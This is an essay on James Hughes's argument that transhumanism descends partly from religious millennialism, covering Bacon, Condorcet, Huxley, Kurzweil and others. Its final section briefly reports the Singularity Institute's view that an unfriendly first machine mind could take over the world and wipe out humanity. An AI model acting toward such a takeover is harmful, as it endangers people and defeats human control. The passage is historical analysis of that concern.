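# James Hughes on the Religious and Millennial Roots of Transhumanism

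## James Hughes and the charge that transhumanism is a religion

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and brain. Its supporters look forward to treatments that slow or stop ageing, drugs and genetic changes that make people cleverer and happier, and, most radically, "uploading", the copying of a human mind into a machine. The modern movement took shape around a group of futurists in southern California in the late 1980s, and its best-known writers describe it as a product of science and humanism. Critics reply that it is a religion, whatever its members call it, because it offers them very long life, bliss and godlike intelligence.

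The American sociologist James Hughes is one of transhumanism's chief organisers, but he agrees with a fair amount of what its critics say. He accepts that transhumanists inherited many of their hopes from religion, and that some of them await superintelligent machines much as believers await the end of days. He still regards transhumanism as a product of the Enlightenment, the European movement of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries whose thinkers trusted reason and science over revelation and inherited authority.

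### Hughes's career and politics

Hughes earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago, taught bioethics there, and later taught health policy at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut. He had been a Buddhist monk, and as a graduate student he founded a left-wing journal, *EcoSocialist Review*. His first book, *Citizen Cyborg*, came out in October 2004, when he was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, an international membership body for transhumanists of all political views. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the association in 1998, and Hughes, as its secretary, helped to build it up afterwards, according to its handbook, Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003). A critical essay on *Citizen Cyborg* in The New Atlantis wrongly called Hughes the association's founder. By November 2004 Hughes and Bostrom had founded the Institute for Ethics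 and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Hughes later directed.

Hughes explained his politics that month to Jamais Cascio, a fellow of the institute, in an interview that later circulated with Ford's *The Next Digital Divide* (2005). He argued that people live better when they have power over their own lives, and that two kinds of domination limit this power. In his view, equality, liberty and solidarity reduce domination by other people, while science and technology reduce domination by nature, including sickness, ageing and death, so anyone who wants to reduce one kind has reason to reduce the other. He wanted enhancement to be safe, regulated and available to everyone, a programme he called democratic transhumanism and later technoprogressivism. This set him against the libertarians who had dominated the movement in the 1990s and who distrusted regulation. In those years he claimed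 a secular ancestry for his programme. He described it as the natural extension of Enlightenment ideas in his 2002 essay *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, on the IEET's site.

### Four different claims

Millennialism is the expectation that a perfect world will soon replace the present one. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars also use it for Jewish, Buddhist and secular movements. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, distinguishes it from other religious hopes by its timing. Many religions place a better life in the distant past or after death, whereas millennialists expect it in the immediate future, for both society and the body.

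The Singularity is the predicted point at which machines more intelligent than humans improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom (2005) quotes at length in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine than people can. Its successor would be better still at design, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the name in 1993. He used an analogy from physics, where a singularity is the centre of a black hole and the known laws no longer yield predictions. Transhumanists disagree about whether such a sudden break is likely, but it is the part of their thinking that most invites comparison with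 millennialism, because the change would be abrupt and total.

When somebody remarks that transhumanism has religious roots, or is "really" religious, the remark can carry any of four meanings:

- Descent: transhumanism came, wholly or partly, out of religion. A historian might argue, for instance, that the hope of abolishing death through medicine grew out of the Christian promise of resurrection.
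- Resemblance: transhumanist beliefs are like religious ones, wherever they came from. An engineer waiting for the Singularity can sound very much like a Christian waiting for the Second Coming.
- Compatibility: a person can be religious and a transhumanist at once. A Mormon may regard life-extending medicine as one of the means by which God intends people to become more like him.
- Identity: transhumanism is itself a religion. A hostile reviewer, in Betterhumans' *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005), called Hughes "an evangelist for the nascent materialist quasi-religion of transhumanism".

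People often confuse these claims, which leads to many bad arguments. Transhumanism could descend from religion without being one, just as chemistry owes much to alchemy but is not alchemy. It could also resemble religion without descending from it, since people everywhere fear death and may arrive at similar hopes independently. Compatibility with Christianity even counts against transhumanism being a religion, because Christianity does not allow its members a second one. A Christian who became persuaded that transhumanism was a religion would therefore have a reason to stay away from it.

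The Betterhumans reviewer starts from the fact that suffering and the knowledge of death have always driven people to religious teachings, which promise a purpose and an eventual escape. Transhumanists, being materialists, reject those teachings, yet they offer an end to suffering, powers "akin to gods", and perhaps immortality by other means. They also have their infidels, the opponents of enhancement whom Hughes scolds throughout the book. These are all points of resemblance, and some of them are fair. But to call transhumanism a "faith" with "dogma", the reviewer needs a further premise about what makes something a religion, and never supplies one. By using the term "quasi-religion", the reviewer more or less concedes the gap. Later writers have tried to fill it. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, a 2026 article, Horváth and Lovász take their definition of religion from the psychologist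 William James, who looked to experiences that shape a person's identity, and by that definition they count transhumanism as a religion.

Hughes accepts three of the four claims, with limits: that transhumanism descends from religion, resembles it and is compatible with it. He considers the first partly true because the Enlightenment redirected older religious hopes towards science. He sees a resemblance in some transhumanists and some beliefs, above all among Singularitarians, his word for those whose outlook centres on the Singularity. In *H+ and Religion*, Hughes (2007) argued that followers of many faiths could be transhumanists, but he still called transhumanism a product of Enlightenment humanism. For that reason, he does not accept the fourth claim, that transhumanism is itself a religion.

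### Religion in *Citizen Cyborg*

Hughes set out these positions in papers he wrote after *Citizen Cyborg*. In the book, religion appears mostly as a political force, and mostly one opposed to transhumanism. Hughes argues there that a new axis, "biopolitics", now cuts across the old division of left and right, with transhumanists at one end and people he calls "bioLuddites", after the English workers who smashed machines, at the other. In *Review of Citizen Cyborg*, the lawyer Linda MacDonald Glenn (2005) describes him as a Buddhist looking for a "middle way" between the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's optimism about technology and the novelist Aldous Huxley's dread of it. She also thinks he spends too much of the book bashing his opponents, which she finds rather un-Buddhist.

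The religious opponents are mainly Christian conservatives. They hold, in the summary of Forman (2005), in *Transhumanism's Vital Center*, that people have a specific nature from the embryo onwards, that the God of the Bible designed it, and that nobody may tamper with it. Frank Forman, an economist who liked the book, wished that Hughes had pointed out that these opponents cite no chapter and verse. Hughes's manner towards them was evidently rough. Even the admiring review in Boing Boing's *Humanist transhumanism* (2005) has him dismissing them as "superstitious religious thugs" of the kind who once condemned interracial marriage as unnatural. (The phrase is the reviewer's.)

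Hughes also finds religious ideas in the arguments of opponents who are not religious. The New Atlantis quotes him on a "deep Puritan strain" in the bioLuddite movement, an anxiety "that control over the body will facilitate sin". In the interview with Cascio, a month after the book appeared, he went further and called "human" and "human dignity" empty terms that had entered the language as proxies for "soul". He was criticizing the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who defends human nature in secular terms and declines to say exactly what it consists of. So in 2004 Hughes was already arguing that the secular case against enhancement can be religion in disguise. Within three months, the Betterhumans reviewer turned the same kind of argument on him. Both versions are weak because showing that an idea once had a religious form does not show that it is false. The critic in The New Atlantis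 recognized this and asked whether the Puritans might have had a point about too much control over the body.

Religious allies are harder to find in *Citizen Cyborg*. Forman picks out an alliance on the opposing side, between Christian opponents of biotechnology and the left-wing activist Jeremy Rifkin, who opposes the buying and selling of living things. When Hughes listed progressives' natural allies for Cascio, he named women defending their reproductive rights, disabled people and the world's poor, and expressly left out the Christian Right. But he did not treat religious belief as a bar to membership. Glenn notes that he stresses the association's condemnation of "religious intolerance", which it ranks with racism and sexism. In *Transhumanism and Christian Social Concern* (August 2005), the theologian Stephen Garner named Hughes among the transhumanists who saw room for religious values.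 Neither Glenn nor Forman reports any argument in *Citizen Cyborg* that transhumanism grew out of religious prophecy, although Forman praises the book's short history of the movement.

### Max More's rejection of faith

Max More, a British-born philosopher, led the Californian group from which the modern movement grew. He co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later the Extropy Institute. "Extropy", the opposite of entropy, was the group's word for a system's intelligence, order and capacity for improvement. His essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" (1990) gave the word "transhumanism" its modern sense. More (2013) restates the definition in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* as covering philosophies of life that seek to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. In the 1990 essay, he described humanism as a philosophy of life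 that rejects deities, faith and worship and finds its values in human nature and human potential. In his view, transhumanism keeps that rejection and adds the prospect of changing human nature.

Max More has held this view for decades. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) wrote that transhumanists favour values that centre on human well-being "rather than on an external religious authority". He described the traditional believer to the online magazine Inverse as someone who finds this world "kind of grimy, and unpleasant and nasty" and is waiting to leave it. He prefers Aristotle's teaching that people should pursue excellence in this world to Plato's teaching that they should look beyond it.

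More thus denies outright that transhumanism is a religion. He also denies that it is compatible with religion, at least with any religion that rests on faith, since by the magazine's account of his view an "orthodox" transhumanist must give up faith for reason. The word "orthodox" leaves a little room for transhumanists who disagree, and More has been willing to address them. In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, he spoke to Mormon transhumanists, who combine their religion with transhumanism.

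More's case against the resemblance is subtler. In the *Principles of Extropy*, which The Rational Argumentator republished, he rejects "a static utopia" in favour of goals that recede as people approach them. A millennialist expects history to arrive at a perfect state, and More thinks there is no such state. This is a real difference, but millennialists also believe that the great change is close, and rejecting a perfect state doesn't rule out that belief. According to Hughes, the Extropians expected an imminent and total break with the existing social order.

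More's account of the movement's origins conflicts little with Hughes's. Both trace transhumanism to humanism and the Enlightenment, and Hughes then asks where the Enlightenment's own hopes came from.

### Nick Bostrom and the older history

Bostrom is much milder. He wrote *The Transhumanist FAQ* on the association's behalf, and the current online version describes it as an attempt at a broad consensus, so the wording is not only his own. He writes that transhumanism is not a religion, though it might serve "a few of the same functions", such as giving people direction and a sense of something greater to achieve. The difference is that transhumanists rely on reason and experiment in this world and expect no divine help. He even allows that long life, unfading bliss and godlike intelligence used to be "the exclusive thunder of the religious institutions" and are now possible engineering projects.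 He rejects fanaticism and superstition, but writes that certain other kinds of religiosity "may well be compatible" with transhumanism.

He also makes the reply to religious objectors that Forman missed in *Citizen Cyborg*. He points out that nothing in the Bible, the Quran or the Buddhist *Dhammapada* forbids cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. If souls enter the body at conception, freezing cannot drive them out, because healthy children have been born from embryos that doctors froze, thawed and implanted.

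Of the four claims, Bostrom denies only that transhumanism is a religion. He grants that it resembles religion in some ways and can be compatible with it under certain conditions, which puts him closer to Hughes than to More. Any sharp contrast with Hughes has to rest on whether transhumanism descends from religion. The evidence for that contrast is in Bostrom's 2005 history, where he states flatly that "Transhumanism has roots in rational humanism", by which he means reliance on science and critical reason instead of revelation.

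Bostrom's history, however, begins long before rational humanism. Its opening pages cover prehistoric burials, the Taoist schools that sought physical immortality, the alchemists and their elixir, and the Sumerian king Gilgamesh, who finds a plant that would prolong his life and loses it to a snake. Hughes's 2012 history also opens with Gilgamesh. Bostrom uses the old stories to show that the desire to escape human limits is as old as the species, and a desire that everyone has does not need to be passed down from one tradition to another. He remarks that belief in an afterlife did not stop people from trying to extend their earthly lives, and seems to treat the two as separate. Hughes makes the stronger claim that Enlightenment thinkers took over the religious expectation of a transformed world and proposed to fulfil it by science. Bostrom does not argue against this. He leaves millennial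 prophecy out of the early story, but an omission is weaker evidence of disagreement than a denial would be. The *Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology* cites the two histories together as examples of transhumanists claiming humanism and the Enlightenment as their heritage.

In one place Bostrom does discuss a religious line of descent. He traces an "eschatological version" of the Singularity, concerned with the final destiny of the universe, from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to the physicist Frank Tipler. He writes that these ideas have not caught on among transhumanists, who should approach such large questions "without resorting to wishful thinking or mysticism". Two years earlier, in the FAQ, he had included Tipler's book in his survey of the movement's antecedents, commenting that its blend of science and religion put some readers off. He seems to see this as a religious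 influence on transhumanism, but a minor one.

Bostrom's main Renaissance source fits less easily into a purely secular history of transhumanism. He calls the *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), by the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, a landmark of the period, and quotes its declaration that man may fashion himself in whatever form he prefers and rise to "the superior orders whose life is divine". Bostrom does not mention who is speaking, but Hughes, who quotes the same speech, notes that Pico wrote it as the words of God.

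## Hughes's history of transhumanism from religious prophecy to modern science

Pico's speech matters to Hughes because in it God gives human beings permission to remake themselves. Hughes discusses it early in his 2012 history, which argues from three premises. The first is that people originally expressed their hopes for longer life, better bodies and a just society through religion and magic. The second is that Enlightenment writers took up those hopes and proposed to fulfil them through science and reason. The third is that today's transhumanists descend from those writers. If these premises are true, transhumanism descends partly from religion, through the Enlightenment. The problem is with the second premise, because Enlightenment writers could have had the same hopes without getting them from religion.

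### From Gilgamesh to Bacon

Hughes begins with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which the king fails to find immortality, learns that building a city is the greater work, and returns to Uruk. The poem is a poor example of millennialism because Gilgamesh does not expect a new world and comes to accept the existing one.

The biblical passages fit Hughes's argument better. Isaiah foretells that God will destroy death and that the dead will rise (25:8 and 26:19). In 1 Corinthians 15, Paul tells his readers they will all change "in the twinkling of an eye" and become imperishable. Hughes claims that every millennial prophecy, including a Buddhist one, promises both a better society and a better body. But Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, traces Christian millennialism to the thousand-year reign in Revelation 20. In her account, the Hebrew prophets hoped for the restoration of Israel and had no notion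 of an earthly golden age before a new creation. Isaiah is therefore millennial only in Hughes's broad sense of the word.

Hughes thinks that religious expectation and scientific imagination probably began to mix in the Renaissance, among alchemists such as Paracelsus and Christian humanists such as Pico. Pico's *Oration* gives a Christian reason for self-transformation, which is evidence that transhumanism has Christian roots. But man is to rise towards the divine by his "intellect and judgment", and God does not mention medicine or machines in the lines Hughes quotes.

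Medicine arrives with the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon, whose *New Atlantis* gives Hughes's title its first date, 1626. Bacon describes an imaginary island without slavery or poverty, where a religiously tolerant scientific elite governs and does research with the goal of "effecting all things possible". Hughes lists what these scientists are working towards:

- the conquest of disease
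- longer life and slower ageing
- "the restitution of youth to some degree"
- greater strength and the control of pain
- the "making of new species" and the transplanting of one species into another

Bacon's list very closely matches what transhumanists want today. They too hope to slow ageing and redesign living things, and they too would give the job to research institutes. The list matches the older prophecies only in part. Isaiah and Paul had promised an end to death, and the alchemists had looked for an elixir of life, so Bacon's hopes for long life and restored youth had religious and magical forerunners. But nobody in the earlier texts that Hughes cites hopes to make new species. Bacon also isn't a millennialist by Hughes's own definition, at least on this evidence, because the island already exists, its scientists work patiently, and nobody there expects the rest of the world to change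 soon.

The list alone can't show that Bacon got any of these aims from religion, but his *Novum Organum* (1620) offers better evidence. At the end of its second book, he writes that humanity lost both its innocence and its dominion over nature at the Fall, and that faith can partly restore the innocence and the arts and sciences can partly restore the dominion. Proving inheritance from religion requires passages like this, in which a writer names the religious doctrine behind his programme.

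### From Condorcet to Julian Huxley

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, comes closest to the prophets' double promise. Hughes (2010) quotes him at length in *Problems of Transhumanism*, a series of essays for the IEET's site. In a sketch of human progress published in 1795, Condorcet divided history into nine stages and described a future tenth, in which people would end oppression, ignorance and the need to toil. Medicine would improve until only accidents or a very slow wearing out of the body caused death, and the average lifespan would have "no assignable value". This progress would vary in speed but "never be reversed", barring some general cataclysm.

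Benjamin Franklin and the English philosopher William Godwin also thought that people would eventually conquer disease and death. In *D'Alembert's Dream* (1769), Denis Diderot suggested that someone might take a brain apart and put it back together later, that animal-human hybrids might be possible, and that sophisticated machines might have minds. Hughes presents all these men as heirs of the millennial tradition, but he doesn't show where any of them got their ideas.

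In nineteenth-century America, religion and bodily improvement mixed openly. Members of the Oneida community, a long-lived commune, believed that the Millennium had already come. They gave up marriage and private property and arranged matings to produce more perfect children. The Seventh-day Adventists, who grew out of a movement that expected the end of the world, preached a strict diet. In 1844 Joseph Smith announced the Mormon doctrine that human beings can become gods. Socialists had similar hopes. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), which inspired hundreds of socialist clubs, the citizens of the future have achieved "a general improvement of the species". These cases show how easily millennial hopes combine with hopes for human improvement. They are weaker evidence that one came from the other, and Hughes names no later scientist who learned from Oneida.

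Hughes calls eugenics the most influential movement of this kind in the period, and he mentions the charge that transhumanism is a liberal form of it. He replies that almost all transhumanists defend reproductive freedom, and that they look back instead to British Marxist scientists. J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1923 that people would one day choose their own genetic traits. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929, though Hughes dates it to 1926), J. D. Bernal imagined people colonising space in modified bodies with their brains linked to machines. Both men expected a worldwide revolution to speed up science as well as end capitalism, so their thinking also had a millennial element.

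Hughes turns next to the biologist Julian Huxley, a friend of Haldane's. He writes that Huxley coined "transhumanism" in the 1920s, but the passage he quotes is from 1957. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, trace Huxley's first use of the word to a lecture in 1951. They also explain the mistake, which Bostrom made too. Huxley published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927 and added the lecture to a revised edition thirty years later, so writers who found the word there gave it the date of the original.

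The French engineer Jean Coutrot used the term before Huxley, in 1939, for several rather vague ideas, including the idea that humanity has changed before and will go on changing. In 1940 the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote of the "transhumanism" of Saint Paul, by which he meant the human capacity to go beyond oneself and meet God.

The corrected history supports Hughes's argument about religious roots better than his own version does. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, describes how Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future in February 1951 and named it Transhumanism. He may have found the word in Lighthall, or he may equally have heard it through his brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, who was a friend of Coutrot's. Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will settle the question. Huxley certainly knew a religious version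 of the idea at first hand. Teilhard de Chardin had written in 1949 of people "trans-humanizing" themselves, and Huxley later wrote the introduction to the English translation of Teilhard's main book.

The link from Huxley to the present movement is looser. Dunér observes that today's transhumanists rarely say much about him, and she calls the movement's history contested. Hughes fills part of the gap with the New York futurist FM-2030, an Iranian diplomat's son born Fereidoun Esfandiary. In the 1970s, FM-2030 described his own time as a "transhuman" period leading to a posthuman one. More's Californian group followed a decade later.

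### Likeness and inheritance

Hughes gives two different accounts of where transhumanist hopes come from. At the start of his 2012 article he calls them "ancient and transcultural aspirations". Two pages later he says Enlightenment thinkers took over millennial hopes, and he cites earlier scholars for the thesis that ideas of progress are "secularizations of Christian eschatology". Only the secularization thesis implies that transhumanist hopes descend from religious ones, since Condorcet could have held a universal hope without drawing on Isaiah.

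*The Compatibility of Religion and Transhumanism* (2012) draws a distinction that would help Hughes here, between a thin commitment to transforming human beings and Transhumanism with a capital T, a specific Enlightenment ideology. The thin commitment can turn up anywhere, but the ideology has a history, so it makes sense to ask what its founders had read and believed.

The German philosopher Karl Löwith set out a famous version of the secularization thesis in *Meaning in History* (1949). He argued that ancient Jews and Christians were the first to see history as a drama with a final goal that gives every event its meaning. He thought modern believers in progress kept this view of history but removed God from it. As Svenungsson recounts, Löwith traced the idea from Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who expected an age of the Holy Spirit, through Lessing and Hegel to Marx, and even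 to the Third Reich, which had driven Löwith into exile.

Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in the 1960s that Löwith had mistaken parallels for proof. Blumenberg agreed that modern ideas of political emancipation resemble medieval ideas of redemption, but he argued that what passes from one epoch to the next is "the inheritance of problems". Christians had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole is for. When Europeans lost confidence in the Christian answer, they still felt obliged to answer the question, so they stretched the idea of progress to fit. Blumenberg also argued that in eschatology the end breaks into history from outside, whereas progress grows out of what people are already doing.

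Hughes had partly conceded this last point in 2010, when he wrote that steady improvement is clearly different from the dominant Christian story, in which little changes until Christ returns. But some Christians expected to help build the kingdom themselves. The Puritan settlers of New England, according to Svenungsson, generally thought it would come through prayerful effort, and in the nineteenth century believers of this kind campaigned against slavery and founded schools. For such Christians, moving to a secular belief in progress would have been a small change.

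To prove that Joachim's ideas influenced a later thinker, a historian needs to trace them through a chain of people who knew each other's work. Similar ideas are not enough. In the 1840s the philosopher Friedrich Schelling discovered that his views on the future of the church were very close to Joachim's, so he had evidently not taken them directly from Joachim, though some of Joachim's influence may have reached him indirectly. Matthias Riedl, a scholar of Joachim, has traced such a chain for the communists. He follows Joachim's ideas to radical Franciscans in the thirteenth century, and from them to Thomas Müntzer, a leader of the German Peasants' Revolt. Along the way, Joachim's peaceful transition to a new age became an uprising of the poor. Friedrich Engels later claimed both Joachim and Müntzer as forerunners.

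Hughes supplies no such chain for Condorcet, Godwin or Diderot, and Condorcet is the one he most needs. His case is stronger for Pico, whose text has God speaking directly, and for Immanuel Kant, whom he quotes in 2010 arguing on religious grounds that humanity is bound to progress. Bacon's remarks on the Fall and Huxley's dealings with Teilhard also support his case. Blumenberg's argument does not contradict the claim that transhumanists descend from the Enlightenment.

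Blumenberg's account allows for a modest kind of descent from Christianity, even in Condorcet's case. Someone who hopes to defeat death through medicine may be giving a new answer to a question that Christians had kept alive. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, makes a much stronger claim, that the movement is a "survival of Christian religious ideology" in secular guise. Blumenberg's objection applies much more strongly to Sherbert than to Hughes, because Sherbert's thesis requires the Christian content itself to have lasted.

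### Faith in progress against rational uncertainty

In 2010, when he was leaving the board of the World Transhumanist Association after eight years, Hughes wanted to identify the unsolved problems that transhumanism had inherited from the Enlightenment. He was looking for conflicts among principles that transhumanists themselves hold. In the introduction to his essays, he explains that the objection that enhancement threatens the soul is different because it comes from outside the Enlightenment.

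Hughes described several contradictions in transhumanism in a series of essays and in a journal article, "Contradictions from the Enlightenment Roots of Transhumanism". According to the article's abstract on PhilArchive, reason undermines itself and needs some irrational support. Most transhumanists are atheists, yet their belief in the power of intelligence generates new theologies. Hughes gives the example of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a transhumanist group whose members expect natural beings to become very like gods. In other essays in the series, he discusses the conflicts between liberal democracy and rule by experts, and between universal morality and relativism.

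The conflict over progress is the most relevant to Hughes's history. Christians were sure that history would end in the Kingdom of Heaven. Hughes argues that most Enlightenment thinkers inherited this certainty, but expected humanity to go on improving itself instead. They also prized scientific reasoning, which cannot guarantee progress. Humanity may regress or destroy itself, and people can reasonably doubt whether a given change is progress.

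Charles Darwin wrote in 1859 that natural selection works for the good of each being, so that bodies and minds "will tend to progress towards perfection". Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's defender and Julian Huxley's grandfather, called this sort of belief an error in 1888. He pointed out that organisms adapt to their conditions, and that the change may be downward as well as upward. Hughes agrees with Huxley and compares humanity's course to a random walk through a minefield.

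Transhumanists inherited the Enlightenment's doubts about progress as well as its faith in it. Montesquieu thought that civilizations rise and decay in cycles, and Diderot wondered whether all life might end as an inert sediment. In the 1990s the Extropians made "perpetual progress" their first principle, but by 2002 More was describing a very fast transition to a posthuman condition as likely but not inevitable, and he warned that some people might use biological weapons to destroy the human race. In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the association's board revised its Transhumanist Declaration. The 1998 text had warned against "ill-motivated technophobia" and needless bans, as well as extinction through war or disaster. Hughes voted for the revised text, which added that "not all change is progress", gave much more space to the dangers, and made reducing them an urgent priority.

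Hughes's own solution is a motto from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, "optimism of the will and pessimism of the intellect", meaning that people can achieve progress if they work for it politically, but they can't count on it. In an essay, Phil Torres argued that new technology gives humanity more ways to destroy itself and that transhumanists choose the signs of progress that suit them. They celebrate cures for cancer, for instance, but forget that industrial toxins caused some of the cancers. Hughes thought this criticism necessary, but he found Torres's resigned acceptance of the transhumanist future too bleak to inspire anyone.

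None of this depends on Löwith being right, because even if Condorcet owed nothing to Christian prophecy, he would still have no scientific basis for saying that progress can never reverse. A critic in *The New Atlantis* welcomed Hughes's middle position but complained that he never explained why so many transhumanists are fatalists, certain of either progress or doom. Without an explanation, the critic saw little reason to think the compromise would last. One explanation would be that transhumanists inherited religious beliefs about how history ends, if Hughes could prove it. He had also given an explanation in 2008 that doesn't require this inheritance, arguing that millennialism is a pattern of thought found in many civilizations and that it distorts people's judgment in much the same ways wherever it appears.

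## Millennial thinking in expectations of superintelligent AI

Hughes gave that explanation in "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Earlier research had shown that personality and culture affect how people judge fairly ordinary dangers, such as handguns and nuclear power. Hughes thought that millennial biases affect how people think about the end of civilization, and he hoped that people who learned to recognize these biases would judge the real dangers better.

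### The types of millennialism

Hughes borrows his types from Christian theology, where they differ over what human beings contribute to the coming of the new age.

Premillennialists believe that the new age will come on a fixed schedule, whatever people do, and that things will get much worse first. In the familiar Christian version, the Antichrist rules over a time of suffering called the Tribulations, God carries the faithful to safety in the Rapture, and Christ returns to reign. Until then, believers can only save a few more souls. Hughes sees a secular version in classical Marxism, where capitalism inevitably causes the revolution by ruining the workers.

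Postmillennialists, such as the Christian campaigners against slavery, believe that people have to build the new age themselves. Hughes's secular example is Leninism, because Lenin's followers thought the workers might wander for centuries without a revolutionary party to lead them. Amillennialists think the new age has already begun. Hughes includes among them the early Catholic Church and foreign Communists who believed Stalin's Russia was a paradise.

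Messianism is the belief that a redeemer or a small chosen group will save the world. Hughes treats it as a kind of millennialism in which human action is central, but only the action of a particular leader or movement. His examples include Chinese rebels whose leaders claimed to be the next Buddha, and the popular image of Mao as a modern Moses.

### Four errors of judgment

Hughes warns of four errors that come from thinking in these ways. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, gave them convenient names in a summary, *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008):

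- Utopian optimism: the belief that history is bound to turn out wonderfully.
- Apocalyptic pessimism: the belief that it is bound to end in catastrophe.
- Fatalist passivity: the belief that nothing people do can change the outcome.
- Exclusive messianism: the belief that one person, group or project has a unique part in saving the world.

Hughes admits that each of these attitudes is sometimes right. Americans and Russians had good reason to fear the worst during the Cuban missile crisis, and nobody could do anything about a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars. So he can't tell that someone is wrong just from how hopeful or frightened they are. He recommends a "historically informed cognitive therapy", in which people ask themselves whether they are ignoring evidence that would weaken their reaction.

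Hughes thinks all four errors make people underrate politics. Fatalists think political action is useless, and messianists want the public to applaud their mission rather than support a policy. People who find politics too slow may also turn to authoritarian leaders or violence.

Hughes doesn't want to eliminate millennial feeling, because it can push institutions to act when they otherwise wouldn't. His best example is the Millennium Bug. Old software stored years as two digits, so in the late 1990s people feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Some bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. Hughes thinks apocalyptic anxiety helped get the work done, though he grants that people still dispute how much of the work was necessary.

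Alarm can also be misplaced. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus because they thought terrorists could use it. A year later, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine.

### Kurzweil, Moravec and Smart

Kurzweil is the most prominent Singularitarian. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolates from curves such as Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months, or grows about a hundredfold in ten years. He finds similar curves in genetics and telecommunications, and argues that wars, plagues and depressions have never altered them. Hughes compares this to premillennialism because in both, the great change arrives on time whatever people do. Some historians of technology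 object that Kurzweil leaves out the technologies that stalled. The technology writer Kevin Kelly noticed that most people who predict an electronic escape from death expect it within their own lifetimes, which suggests wishful thinking.

In his 2007 paper on religion and transhumanism, Hughes wrote that Kurzweil had set the Singularity for 2029, and took the exact date as a sign of millennial thinking. The date was wrong. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and puts the Singularity, when people merge with the machines, at 2045. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* also gives 2045, as Hughes did in 2008. The comparison still holds, because Kurzweil did name a date. But the mistake leaves out the sixteen years in which, on Kurzweil's timetable, people would live alongside machines as capable as themselves,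 which makes the change much slower than Paul's "twinkling of an eye".

The roboticist Hans Moravec expects our "robot children" to replace us. He expects some people to upload their minds and join them in space, while those who stay too long on Earth may have their matter and energy taken by a more advanced being. Hughes calls this "damnation for the late adopters" and compares it to the *Left Behind* novels, a popular evangelical series based on premillennialist belief. In 2007, he also noted that Moravec wants a universal welfare state to keep ordinary humans in comfort, which Hughes thought closer to salvation for everyone, but he left this out in 2008 and 2012. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) also reports that Moravec expects machines to give humanity a "comfortable tribalism" resembling the Garden of Eden. The risk of staying on Earth is also not a punishment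 for unbelief, so the comparison with damnation is weaker than Hughes's later versions make it look.

John Smart, who founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation in California, welcomes the religious comparison. In his "Global Brain" scenario, telecommunications link all people to one another and to machines until a collective intelligence emerges. Smart points out that this closely resembles Teilhard de Chardin's vision of humanity joining into one mind and finally uniting with God. Hughes classes Smart's scenario as postmillennial because it includes most of humanity and completes a long period of social progress.

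### The Singularity Institute and its reply

Hughes applies the word "messianism" only to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which centred on the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. By his account, the institute thought the first machine mind would probably take over the world. Unless its makers had built in friendliness to people from the start, it would ignore people or compete with them for resources, and humanity might die out. A friendly machine could end war and hunger. The outcome therefore depended on whether the few programmers who understood the danger built the first such machine.

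In 2007 Hughes compared these programmers to secret warrior-monks whose rituals ensure that a god is born to defend humanity, though he acknowledged that they were diffident and nonviolent. In 2012 he called their project "magical thinking" and wrote that he had argued this in the 2008 chapter. But in the main text of that chapter he only warns against magical thinking in general and never mentions Yudkowsky or the institute. His detailed argument is therefore the one from 2007.

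"Messianism" fairly describes a small group that believed it had a unique role in saving the world, but "magical thinking" is much less fair. A magician's ritual has no physical connection to the result he wants, whereas a programmer who writes an AI's goals can affect what it does. The institute may have been wrong about how well this would work, but Hughes doesn't identify any step in its plan that relied on magic.

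Hughes said the institute's researchers had "nothing but contempt" for the religious comparison. They replied that fear of a physically possible disaster is quite different from fear of a supernatural one, since medieval believers were in no danger of fire falling from the sky, but people today have nuclear weapons. Hughes called this point cogent and important, but he thought the psychological similarity remained. Someone who believes that only a superintelligence can solve human problems will put everything into building it and see little reason to work on climate change.

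Both sides can be right, because the institute is talking about the danger and Hughes is talking about the people who fear it. A forecast's resemblance to prophecy is a reason to check it for wishful or fearful thinking, but it can't show that the forecast is false. Hughes wrote in 2008 that he was not trying to judge the evidence for such forecasts.

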